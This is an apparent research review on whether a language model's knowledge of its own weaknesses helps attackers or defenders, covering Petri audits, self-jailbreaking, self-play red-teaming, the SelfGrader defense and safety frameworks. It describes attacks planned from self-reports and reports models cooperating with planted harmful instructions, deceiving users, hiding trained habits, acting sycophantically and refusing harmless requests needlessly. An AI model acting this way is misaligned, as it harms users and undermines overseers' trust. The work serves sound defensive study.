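The study used Petri, Anthropic's testing tool for auditor models. In each of 100 scenarios, the target model first read a description of the situation it would face, then answered three questions about where it would be unsure what to do, what it might overlook, and what would most likely make it misbehave. One auditor read these answers before planning its attack, and another planned without them. Each had up to ten turns with the target, which kept no memory of the questions.

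Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several measures, including how disappointing and how concerning the target's behavior was. It did not see the self-report. A second judge, also Opus 4.5, read the self-report, the auditor's plan and the conversation, then answered yes or no to whether the report named a concrete failure, whether a predicted failure happened, whether the auditor built its attack on the report, and whether the target really reflected on its own behavior rather than refusing or confusing its role.

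Zeng and colleagues' main targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each tested in its original form and in 13 variants trained on self-modeling questions. Eleven variants were each trained on a single type of question, one on a mixture, and one on predicting how a judge would score long conversations.

Llama and Qwen behaved somewhat worse, on average, when the auditor had their self-reports, and the difference was larger for the trained variants. This held on all three measures of misconduct that the study compared. For GPT-OSS, however, training made the difference smaller. The pattern was weaker for Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which the study tested only in their original form, and Opus resisted the attacks.

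All of these effects were small, and typically within the margin of error. Zeng and colleagues write that they "do not claim a clear positive downstream effect". They also show the best variant in each family, where the self-report made more difference, but picking the best of 13 noisy results is likely to overstate the effect.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from self-reports. Most of the tests were also ones where the attacker needed the least help, because Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than the three small open models it attacked. Opus 4.5 did resist the attacks, but it had not been trained in self-modeling.

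### Did the auditors use accurate reports?

The second judge's answers show whether the reports were accurate and whether the auditors acted on them. The figures after training in this table are averages over the 13 variants, calculated from Zeng and colleagues' results for each one.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predicted failure happened, before training | 56% | 52% | 53% |
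| A predicted failure happened, after training | 53% | 59% | 51% |
| Auditor built its attack on the report, before training | 69% | 89% | 75% |
| Auditor built its attack on the report, after training | 72% | 85% | 79% |

After training, auditors relied more on self-reports from Llama and GPT-OSS, although those reports had become slightly less accurate, and less on Qwen's, which had become more accurate. If this pattern is real, the auditors were not good at telling which reports to trust. The trained Llama and GPT-OSS models also named a concrete failure more often, and a specific prediction may seem more credible than a vague one whether or not it is right.

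However, every change in the table is smaller than the margin of error on the untrained model's figure, which is about 10 points for accuracy and 6 to 9 points for use. The safer conclusion is that training did not clearly improve the accuracy of these reports, and that auditors used most of them anyway.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. A report counted as accurate if at least one predicted failure happened, so a target that listed many possible failures had more chances to be right. The auditor had also read the list, and if it attacked only where the target predicted weakness, any failure it found would tend to match a prediction, even if the target was just as weak elsewhere. A fair measure would compare the predictions with failures found by auditors that had not read them.

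The second judge may also have mixed up accuracy and safety. It was supposed to leave accuracy blank when the target had done nothing concerning, because there was no failure to compare with the prediction. In one conversation that Zeng and colleagues describe in detail, the target received the lowest possible concern score, but the judge still marked its report as inaccurate. If that happened often, some of the "inaccurate" reports came from targets that behaved well.

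### One striking case

The study's most dramatic result came from the same scenario, in which the target, GPT-OSS-20B, worked on an agent task whose data contained a planted harmful instruction. Zeng and colleagues compared the original model with a variant trained to write edits that would change its own answer.

| Concern score (1 to 10) | Auditor without the report | Auditor with the report |
|---|---|---|
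| Original model | 1 | 1 |
| Trained variant | 2 | 9 |

The trained variant had described several kinds of pressure it expected to give way to. The auditor applied them, and the target began to carry out the harmful instruction. The original model had refused to answer one of the three questions but had given specific answers to the other two. The auditor used those answers, but the target behaved safely throughout.

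This shows that an attack planned around a self-report can succeed, but not that it succeeded because of the report. Each score comes from a single conversation, and two conversations with the same model can go very differently by chance. The target named fairly general pressures, which a capable auditor might have tried without the report. Zeng and colleagues also chose this pair of conversations as an illustration from the study's 4,200 pairs with open models (100 scenarios with each of 42 versions). Among that many pairs, a few large differences are likely even if self-reports have no effect. Since the average effect was small, cases like this must have been rare, or cases in which the auditor did worse with the report must have offset them.

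### Training that changes the target

The trained variants of GPT-OSS-20B received higher misconduct scores than the original model even when the auditor had no self-report. Training the model on questions about its own behavior had apparently made it behave worse. Someone who compared the trained and original models only on attacks that used self-reports could mistake the higher scores for a benefit of better self-knowledge.

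To find out what kind of misconduct had increased, Zeng and colleagues compared each of the 13 variants with the original model on the same 100 scenarios, without self-reports. They related the change in each overall misconduct score to changes in 29 narrower scores, such as deceiving the user or taking drastic action unprompted. Together, changes in the narrower scores accounted for 81 to 87 percent of the variation in the overall changes. Cooperation with human misuse was by far the best predictor, followed by unprompted deception of the user.

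The analysis describes the change in behavior but doesn't explain why training caused it. The same judge gave both the narrow and the overall scores, so it's not surprising that they are closely related. The average changes were also small, at 0.11 points on the ten-point scale for cooperation with misuse and 0.19 for deception.

The study avoids the most obvious form of this mistake by comparing each variant with and without its own report. But the size of the difference can still depend on how vulnerable the target is. If training makes a target weaker, an auditor may succeed without a report and gain little from one. Training might instead make a target more responsive to pressure of any kind, so that every well-planned attack works better. The larger effect in the trained Llama and Qwen variants could therefore come from changed behavior, better reports, or both.

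### Reports used to improve a rubric

In a harmless companion study, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a model's self-reports could help someone else write better instructions for it. The model rated chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on qualities such as correctness and verbosity, using a deliberately confusing rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve the rubric over five rounds. In each round, the rating model judged ten responses, and Opus saw either the model's ratings next to the correct ones or the model's own explanation of how it had decided and where it had gone wrong. Zeng and colleagues then tested the final rubric on 75 new responses.

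Self-reports were less helpful than plain outcomes for every untrained model, including the three Claude models. The models described conflicts in the rubric that did not affect their ratings, so Opus fixed the wrong problem. After self-modeling training, the best variant in each open-model family did better with self-reports than with outcomes, and for GPT-OSS, even the average variant did.

Zeng and colleagues detail one set of runs, in which GPT-OSS-20B rated verbosity. They report the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the model's ratings and the correct ones, so lower is better.

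| | Outcomes as feedback | Self-reports as feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.427 | 0.813 |
| Trained variant | 2.800 | 0.613 |

The trained variant's explanations were shorter and repeated the same few rules, which Opus could correct directly. But the biggest difference in the table comes from the trained variant's poor result with outcomes alone. Opus spent most of that run trying to work out what the rating scale meant. Even with self-reports, the trained variant did worse than the original model did with ordinary feedback, so in this example training created much of the problem that the self-reports helped to solve.

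The two kinds of feedback also overlapped. The model had seen the correct ratings before it explained itself, and its explanations repeated many of them, so Opus was getting some outcomes along with the self-report. The choice of the "best" variant also favors self-reports, because Zeng and colleagues picked the variant where self-reports had the largest advantage over outcomes.

The results from the untrained models are probably the most relevant to an attack search, because a customer who questions a hosted chatbot usually gets a model with no special training in self-modeling. The customer can also already see whether each attempt worked. In this study, replacing that information with the model's explanation gave worse results. The study did not test whether outcomes and a self-report together would beat outcomes alone, which is closer to the choice a red-teamer faces.

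### Reports of planted behaviors

Self-reports have helped more clearly when researchers trained models to give them for a specific auditing task. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden habits, such as deferring to users too readily or favoring a country, and trained them not to confess. An investigator model then tried to discover each habit. The most effective tools in the original study used other models to write varied prompts for the target, so they did not depend on self-knowledge.

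In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own habits. They trained it on hundreds of versions of the same model, each with a different known habit, and then attached it to the AuditBench models, which it had not seen in training. With ten guesses per model, the investigator found the hidden habit 59 percent of the time using the adapter and 53 percent of the time using the next-best tool.

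That is a modest gain over methods that do not question the target model, and the adapters can be badly wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried the approach on versions of Qwen3-14B with seven hidden habits. Depending on the habit and how the model had learned it, the adapter's reports ranged from always correct to never correct. In cases where it almost never found the right habit, it described a wrong one more than 95 percent of the time. Their alternative, a separate adapter trained for each model, detected all seven habits and produced about half as many false descriptions.

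An outside attacker could not easily use either method, because both require the model's weights and the second also requires its fine-tuning data. The reports describe behaviors the model learned in fine-tuning, whereas a jailbreak exploits an input that its developers failed to anticipate. A model might describe those behaviors accurately and still be unable to report anything about such inputs.

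### When a model attacks itself

Some older experiments had a model help to attack itself, which might test self-knowledge more directly. *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) reports that attacks on GPT-4 succeeded for 98 percent of 50 harmful requests when GPT-4 refined the prompts itself, and for 76 percent when the prompts came from a related model, GPT-4 Turbo. But *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (Perel, 2025) reports that in 320 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, models attacking themselves and models attacking each other had the same average success rate, 35.6 percent, although the rates differed by type of attack.

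The 22-point difference for GPT-4 could have arisen without any self-knowledge. An attack search keeps revising a prompt until it works on the target model, so the finished prompt will usually work better on that model than on another. Ramesh and colleagues tried the finished prompts on the other model without revising them for it, so the prompts were fitted only to the original target.

A fairer comparison would let both models refine prompts against the same target, with the same number of attempts. Perel's trials came closer, since each attacker wrote its prompts for a named target, but there were only 20 for each combination of target, attacker and type of attack. Even in a fair comparison, a model could be better at attacking itself without using self-knowledge, because it may write in a style that also works well on it. To show that self-knowledge helped, researchers would have to keep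 the attacker the same and vary the information it has about the target.

### Extra context can help for other reasons

Even then, a true self-report might help for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Audit tools of the trade* when they gave Petri auditors real records of a target's past behavior. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with about 20 audits per combination in each condition. The auditors tried to elicit reward hacking, sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions during coding tasks.

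For reward hacking, the auditors learned mainly what to look for rather than what was peculiar to the target. They received the records and a short abstract of the benchmark the records came from, which described the behavior and how the benchmark elicited it. Average scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, for instance from 1.7 to 6.1 when GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok and from 4.8 to 9.1 when Grok audited itself. Most of the effect remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract.

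The records made no difference when the researchers repeated the test with a different description of reward hacking, and they had no consistent effect on the other two behaviors. Without the abstract-only control, the first result would have looked like strong evidence that auditors benefit from knowing a target's history.

A self-report could work in the same way. Three answers about possible failures in a scenario give the auditor ideas for that scenario, many of which would apply to any model. Zeng and colleagues compared auditors with a self-report to auditors with nothing in its place, so their design cannot separate the effect of knowledge about the target from the effect of a useful list of suggestions.

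The choice of auditor also matters a lot. With no extra material, Grok 4.5's average reward-hacking score was 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol audited it and 4.8 when Grok did. So a small benefit from self-reports with one auditor could easily disappear with another.

### How to test it cleanly

A clean test would keep the target, auditor and scenarios the same and change only the report. It would have at least four conditions:

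| What the auditor receives | What comparing it with a true report measures |
|---|---|
| No report | The total effect of having a report |
| A shuffled report, which the target wrote about another scenario | The value of predictions about this particular scenario |
| An outsider's report about the target in the same scenario | The value of asking the target and not another model |
| A true report | – |

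All the reports should have the same length and format, and the auditor should receive the same introduction to each. Otherwise it may rely on one kind more for superficial reasons. Experimenters should shuffle reports among similar scenarios, because an auditor would quickly detect that a report about medical advice is unrelated to a coding task.

The outsider's report is the most important control for security, because it shows whether the target's own account is worth restricting. One version of this control should give the outsider only the scenario, to measure the value of general suggestions. A second version should also let it study records of the target's behavior, as the researcher agent did in *Agent Hacks Agents*. The outsider should be about as capable as the target. Adding a stronger outsider would show what a well-equipped attacker could do without the target's help.

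Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have already made a comparison like this for harmless decisions, such as predicting whether a patient has heart disease. A predictor model saw how a target had answered one question and guessed its answer to a similar one, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

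gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, it produces 30 percent of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the targets' own explanations produced between 11 and 37 percent of the possible improvement. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

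This is some of the better evidence that a target's account of itself contains information that an outsider's account lacks. But these outsiders only had to agree with the target on one question, so they might have done better after studying more of its behavior. Between 5 and 15 percent of the targets' own explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictor models guessed wrong. An attacker can discard a bad explanation after a failed attempt, but that attempt still counts toward its query limit.

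Every condition should have the same query budget, and every question to the target should count toward it. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the auditors with self-reports benefited from three extra questions to the target, so a fair test would give auditors without a report three more turns to attack. If an outsider studies the target, any queries used to collect the records should also count, unless the records were already public.

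Researchers should measure the reports' accuracy separately, using attacks planned by auditors that have not seen the reports. If accurate reports then helped more than inaccurate ones, that would be better evidence for self-knowledge than a difference in average success. Where possible, a program should decide whether an attack worked. Otherwise, the judge should not know which report the auditor had.

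If the test includes trained targets, the auditor should also use each version's reports to attack the other version. If the trained version's reports help the auditor attack the original model more than the original's own reports do, the reports themselves must have become more useful, because the target has not changed. If they help only against the trained version, the two versions may have different weaknesses, or training may have made the target easier to attack.

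The test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. If 10 percent of audits succeed without a report, detecting a rise to 15 percent requires about 680 audits in each condition, assuming a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. With 100 audits per condition, the test would reliably detect only a rise to about 25 percent or more. Running the same scenarios in every condition would reduce the number of audits needed. But the results of Slater and colleagues suggest that the test needs to be repeated with several auditors, which would increase the number.

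## What do defenders gain from a model that knows its own weaknesses?

A developer can use a model's self-knowledge to retrain it, which an outsider to a hosted model cannot do. A weakness that the model correctly reports can become a training example, and a model that kept finding its own weaknesses could keep supplying new examples. Researchers have proposed training models to do this, and several groups have built systems that come close.

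### Training a model to find its own failures

Most training scores each of a model's answers separately. Pres, Li, Ruis and colleagues argue in *Position* that some failures show up only when a developer compares several answers. Their main example is sycophancy, where each answer may look reasonable but the answer changes with the user's stated opinion. They propose scoring groups of answers for consistency, including consistency between a model's descriptions of itself and its behavior. A developer could make these two more consistent by changing the descriptions to fit the behavior, which would give the model better self-knowledge, or by changing the behavior to fit the descriptions.

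For red-teaming, the model would receive a rule and write an input meant to make it break that rule. The same model would then answer the input in a separate query. The attempt scores 0 if the answer breaks the rule and −1 if it doesn't, and the developer keeps the inputs that worked. In the reverse use of the proposal, the developer trains the model to refuse those inputs or otherwise keep to the rule.

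Because one model both writes the attack and answers it, training on this objective could raise the score by making the model easier to break, without improving its attacks. An appendix to *Position* describes training one side of a consistency relation while holding the other fixed, which would prevent this. A high score also wouldn't prove self-knowledge, since an input that breaks almost any model counts as much as one that exploits a weakness specific to this model.

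*Position* reports no experiments, and nobody seems to have tested this objective directly. Zeng and colleagues came close when they trained models to write edits that would change the models' own answers, but they counted any change, whether or not it broke a rule.

Pres and colleagues discuss several safety objections to their proposal. A model might learn to satisfy whoever judges its consistency without becoming consistent, and plausible explanations easily persuade people. Strong pressure for consistency might also lead the model to form a stable representation of itself, because that is more compact than storing many separate facts. Such a model might recognize when people are testing it and behave well only then.

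They reply that a model that reliably describes its own behavior should be easier to oversee, and might even report that it intends to deceive. This is true if the training works, but a developer most needs the report when training has failed, and then the report may also be false. Consistency can also preserve a fault. Pres and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built to study sycophancy.

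They also point out that a model can avoid contradicting itself by being overly cautious, so they recommend rewarding helpfulness during the same training. Any defense that trains a model on its own failures has this problem, and the way to detect it is to count needless refusals along with successful attacks.

### One model as attacker and defender

Self-play, in which one model learns to attack and defend at the same time, is the closest thing to a test of the proposal. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained five models this way in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In each round, the model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers it as the defender, without seeing the reasoning behind the attack. A separate classifier determines which role wins. The two roles receive opposite rewards, so the defender gains nothing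 by becoming easier to break. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those, since otherwise the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would answer every input safely if the game reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender can always get a reward of zero by refusing, so its equilibrium reward cannot be negative. If some input still led to an unsafe answer and a negative reward for the defender, the attacker would do better by switching to that input, so the game would not be at equilibrium. "Safe" here means that the model that assigns the rewards classifies the answer as safe. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

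The table shows results before and after training for four models that already had ordinary safety training. The two adaptive attacks were not run on Llama.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed, disguised harmful requests | 86.6% → 53.9% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 74.2% → 37.2% | 67.5% → 21.4% |
| Success of an adaptive attack on a single request | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% | – |
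| Success of an adaptive attack over several turns | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% | – |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 99.2% → 96.6% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 98.4% → 93.6% |

The models became harder to attack, and judges not used in training scored the adaptive attacks. But the multi-turn attack still succeeded most of the time. The models also needlessly refused more of the disguised harmless requests, by 1 to 5 percentage points. All four models answered slightly more of the plain harmless requests that only sound dangerous than they had before.

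Low refusal rates on harmless requests depended on details of the training. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step, Llama answered only 52.8 percent of the disguised harmless requests. A rival defense they tested on Llama nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also cut the share of plain harmless requests the model answered from 92.4 percent to 0.4 percent.

Self-play also did better than training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. With the same additional fine-tuning for conversation, the disguised harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 50.5 percent of the time after training on fixed attacks and 37.2 percent of the time after self-play. This suggests that an attacker that adapts during training is useful, but it doesn't show that the attacker has to be the same model as the defender.

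Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, tested that more directly by comparing their self-play system with a version that did not use one shared model for both roles. Before training, six attack methods succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 38.6–94.5 percent of the time. Training with the shared model reduced this range to 1.3–3.0 percent, and training without it reduced it to 4.9–7.1 percent. Sharing a model also worked better for the three other models tested, though sometimes only slightly.

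This advantage might come from the model's knowledge of its own weaknesses or from practice. A model that plays both attacker and defender learns from both roles, and writing attacks may teach it to recognize them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a different attacker with the same practice and skill.

Wang and colleagues don't show how much the training increased needless refusals, because they give no figure for the undefended models. The trained models refused 24 to 25 percent of the safe requests in a test designed to provoke such mistakes, compared with 28 to 36 percent for models with four other defenses. The trained models also lost some general ability. Llama 3 8B's score on grade-school math fell from 84.5 to 75.3 percent, and Qwen's score on a broad knowledge exam fell from 79.5 to 72.6 percent.

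The attack success rates in the two studies are not comparable, so they don't show that one kind of training is better. Both studies used the same published attack method on Qwen2.5-7B, but before training it succeeded 80.4 percent of the time in one and 30.5 percent in the other. The final rates were 2.4 and 18.5 percent.

### The attacker that training leaves behind

Self-play produces an attacker along with the defender. Wang and colleagues tested their attacker on other companies' models, and it succeeded on 59 percent of harmful requests to GPT-4o, 44 percent to Gemini 2.0 and 31.5 percent to Claude 3.5. Those models are old, but the attacker started from a small open model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains the attacker and defender as two separate models, recommends keeping the attacker and the attacks it writes in controlled settings. A developer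 that uses one model for both roles can't do this if it publishes the weights, because they include the attacker.

OpenAI kept its attacker, GPT-Red, separate from the models it was hardening. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while training against many defenders produced more variety. To check whether GPT-5.6 had learned to resist more than the particular attacks it was trained on, they trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it after withholding whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks in these tests. On one difficult class of direct attacks, the share resisted rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for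 GPT-5.6.

This is some of the best evidence that a developer can turn automated attacks into lasting improvements. The work used no self-reports, but it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Accurate self-knowledge could be more useful to a developer without the computing power for a search on that scale, but nobody has measured how much computation it would save.

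### Grading requests before answering them

A model that answers a disguised harmful request may still recognize it as harmful when its only task is to judge the request. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, use this to detect jailbreaks. By default, the target model itself grades each request from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and again for harmlessness, before it answers. SelfGrader looks at the probabilities that the model gives to the possible grades, drops the least likely ones and takes a weighted average of the rest. If *m* is the average grade for harmfulness and *b* the average for harmlessness, then

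score = ½*m* + ½(100 − *b*),

and SelfGrader blocks any request that scores above 50. A request with an *m* of 60 and a *b* of 30 scores 65, so the model never answers it.

On Llama 3 8B, six kinds of attack produced a harmful answer 10 percent of the time without a defense and 0.1 percent of the time with SelfGrader. SelfGrader let through 2.5 percent of attacks on average, and 11.8 percent of those that used several languages. This share is more informative than the rate of harmful answers, which was already low without a defense because the model refused most attacks. SelfGrader wrongly blocked 1.9 percent of harmless requests.

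Most of that restraint comes from the second grade. Without it, SelfGrader blocked 29.3 percent of harmless requests. The model also needed examples of correctly graded requests in its instructions to judge usefully. When Zhang and colleagues removed these examples, 70.3 percent of attacks got through.

Several tests of SelfGrader used adaptive attacks. One searched for wording that would get a request past the screen and never succeeded. Three others revised their inputs using feedback from both the target and the screen. Their average success rate was about 40 points lower with SelfGrader than with Llama Guard, another screening model, and about 25 points lower than with GuardReasoner, which reasons before it decides. The tests used existing attack methods and fairly small target models. An attacker trained against SelfGrader, as GPT-Red was trained against its targets, would be a harder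 test.

SelfGrader relies on a model's knowledge of which requests are harmful, and only loosely on its self-knowledge. The model grades the request and does not predict its own answer, so another model could do the grading. Whoever runs the model also decides whether to use this safeguard. A company can put it in front of a hosted model, but someone with a private copy of the weights can leave it out.

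### When a self-report is falsely reassuring

A developer can easily test a weakness that a model reports, but may stop testing if the model reports none. Blandfort and Pawar's models tended to predict better behavior than they showed, and two studies from 2026 help explain why a developer can't assume that a model's reports match its behavior.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions on four tasks, then observed what the models did. The tasks tested risk-taking (through a card game), sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. The researchers ran each model many times with different settings and system prompts, and correlated its reports with its behavior across those runs.

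| | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Models' reports about their own sycophancy predicted their behavior about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. The relationship disappeared when they were in separate conversations. The models still described themselves similarly, but their sycophantic behavior changed, which suggests that the earlier questions and answers had been influencing it. For implicit bias, the relationship was stable but reversed, and models behaved more stereotypically in the runs where they reported a stronger intention to be unbiased.

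Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between their self-reports and their behavior in separate conversations. Giving the models a fictional character to play made their reports more consistent from one conversation to the next, but didn't make any other model's behavior match those reports, so consistent self-reports can still be inaccurate.

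Kocielnik and colleagues advise developers to collect a model's self-report and observe its behavior in separate sessions, as Gondil did and as Zeng and colleagues did. If a developer asks a model whether it will give in to pressure and then applies the pressure in the same conversation, the question itself may affect how the model behaves.

In a second study, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside four open-weight models. They added patterns to a model's activations while it filled in a questionnaire about risk or played a game of chance. If one internal disposition governed the model's answers and its play, the same pattern should have changed both.

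Patterns derived from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the model's questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but its behavior in none of 40. Patterns derived from the model's own choices in the games changed its behavior in all 16 tests but had little effect on its answers. Patterns derived from instructions to take risks in a particular game often changed both, but only about a third of their effect on behavior remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a tendency to choose larger numbers.

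Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a pattern that changed answers with one that changed behavior, and reversed one of them. In 69 to 89 percent of these combinations, depending on the model, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

The researchers created these states artificially, so the percentages don't indicate how often the states arise in normal use. The study also covered only risk-taking. But the results show that a model's self-description can change while its behavior stays the same. Training could have the same effect if it rewarded a model for describing itself as safe without checking its behavior.

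### Using self-reports to guide tests

Suppose a developer has a list of 100 possible weaknesses, of which 10 are real. The model correctly flags 6 of the real ones and wrongly flags 9 of the others. Testing the 15 flagged items finds 6 weaknesses, whereas finding 6 by testing in random order would take about 55 tests on average. But 4 of the 85 unflagged items are also real weaknesses, so the chance that an unflagged item is real has only fallen from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If the developer treats all 85 as safe, an attacker could still exploit those 4.

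Self-reports also cannot show how often a model fails overall. If 300 tests chosen at random from one type of input produce no failures, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate for that type is below about 1 percent. This conclusion does not follow if the developer used the model's reports to choose the 300 inputs, because the untested inputs are the ones where the model predicted no failure. Gondil's proposal to accept confident predictions and send the rest to a person has a similar problem, because no one reviews the confident predictions that are wrong.

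A developer could therefore divide its test budget among weaknesses the model reports, random inputs, and attackers that have not read the reports. The random tests would show how much the reports miss. The attackers are necessary because real attackers don't choose inputs at random. *Claudini* proposes an automated search for new attack methods as a minimum test, and that search would work for this part. When a report leads to a real failure, the developer should fix the cause, as Mao and colleagues' patches did, because many other inputs will usually trigger the same weakness.

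### Which side gains more

Attackers need to find only one failure that serves their purpose, while a developer would have to find all of them. But the developer can start before release and repair what it finds. Whether a model's self-knowledge helps attackers or the developer more depends on how much it improves the attackers' search compared with the developer's repairs.

Suppose a model has *N* weaknesses. The developer finds and repairs each with probability *q*, and an attacker finds each remaining one with probability *a*. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one weakness is

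1 − [1 − *a*(1 − *q*)]^*N*.

The table uses 20 weaknesses and invented values for *q* and *a*.

| Who benefits from self-knowledge | Repaired (*q*) | Found by the attacker (*a*) | Attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 10% | 64% |
| Developer and attacker | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Developer only | 80% | 10% | 33% |
| Attacker only | 50% | 20% | 88% |

If self-knowledge doubles the attacker's chance of finding each remaining weakness, it lowers the developer's risk only if it also cuts the number of remaining weaknesses by more than half. In the second row, the developer repairs an average of 16 of the 20 weaknesses instead of 10. That leaves 4 instead of 10, which is just enough to lower the risk.

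A developer can do better by questioning the model before release and fixing the weaknesses it reports. An attacker who later asks the same questions will then mostly learn of weaknesses that no longer exist, so *a* may hardly rise, provided the fixes still work when the attacker varies the input. The developer can also keep the best source of self-reports private, for instance by using Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters only in testing. Training the product to report on its own behavior is riskier, since GPT-OSS-20B behaved slightly worse after Zeng and colleagues did this.

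The developer keeps much of its advantage after release if it hosts the model, but it can't repair published weights that other people are running. With open weights, self-reports would mainly help someone attacking a company whose agent runs on the model, because removing the safeguards from a private copy doesn't affect the company's copy. Even that attacker would gain little from the model's self-knowledge at present, because Gemini 4 Argon already broke three leading open-weight models in nearly all of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios.

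## Should accurate self-knowledge be treated as a capability that raises security risk?

The leading AI companies publish the rules they use to decide which of a model's abilities are dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Google's and Anthropic's rules set no threshold for a model's ability to predict its own failures. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to covering this ability, under the name "self-reasoning", but sets no threshold for it either.

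### What the frameworks count as dangerous

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a critical capability level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. The levels for misuse cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Other levels cover models that speed up or automate AI research.

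For misuse, Google compares the expected harm with a world that has no generative AI. That baseline works for judging whether a model helps people build weapons, but it would not isolate the effect of self-knowledge, because an attacker who can't ask the target model about itself can still use other AI models.

In April 2026 Google added "tracked" capability levels for significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level. One of them combines situational awareness, a model's ability to discover and use details of the setting it runs in, with stealth, its ability to get around basic oversight. It applies when Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This level concerns a model that acts against its developer, whereas a jailbreak starts with a person. Situational awareness is also a different ability from self-prediction, since a model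 might recognize every safety test and still be unable to predict which requests would jailbreak it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and one covers AI that automates the work of large research teams. None covers self-knowledge. Anthropic expects that models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests, but it sets no threshold for situational awareness. The policy mentions finding jailbreaks only as a task for defenders. Anthropic wants its internal red-teaming to become better at this than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined (these programs pay outsiders to report flaws).

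OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing a "High" model, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework covers a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

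OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also names five research areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet the criteria. Self-knowledge is not among them. The closest are sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) and undermining safeguards. These categories may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation, but in August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

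The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, lists self-reasoning among 14 kinds of capability that might lead to a "systemic" risk. Self-reasoning includes a model's ability to reason about itself and to detect whether someone is testing it. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, companies can rely on the chapter to comply with the EU's AI Act.

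Self-reasoning, read broadly, includes predicting one's own failures. But companies have to consider it only when they look for risks. The measurable tiers, which work like thresholds, apply to the risks themselves, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. Self-reasoning appears again under loss of control, so the drafters, like Google, were probably thinking of a model that resists oversight.

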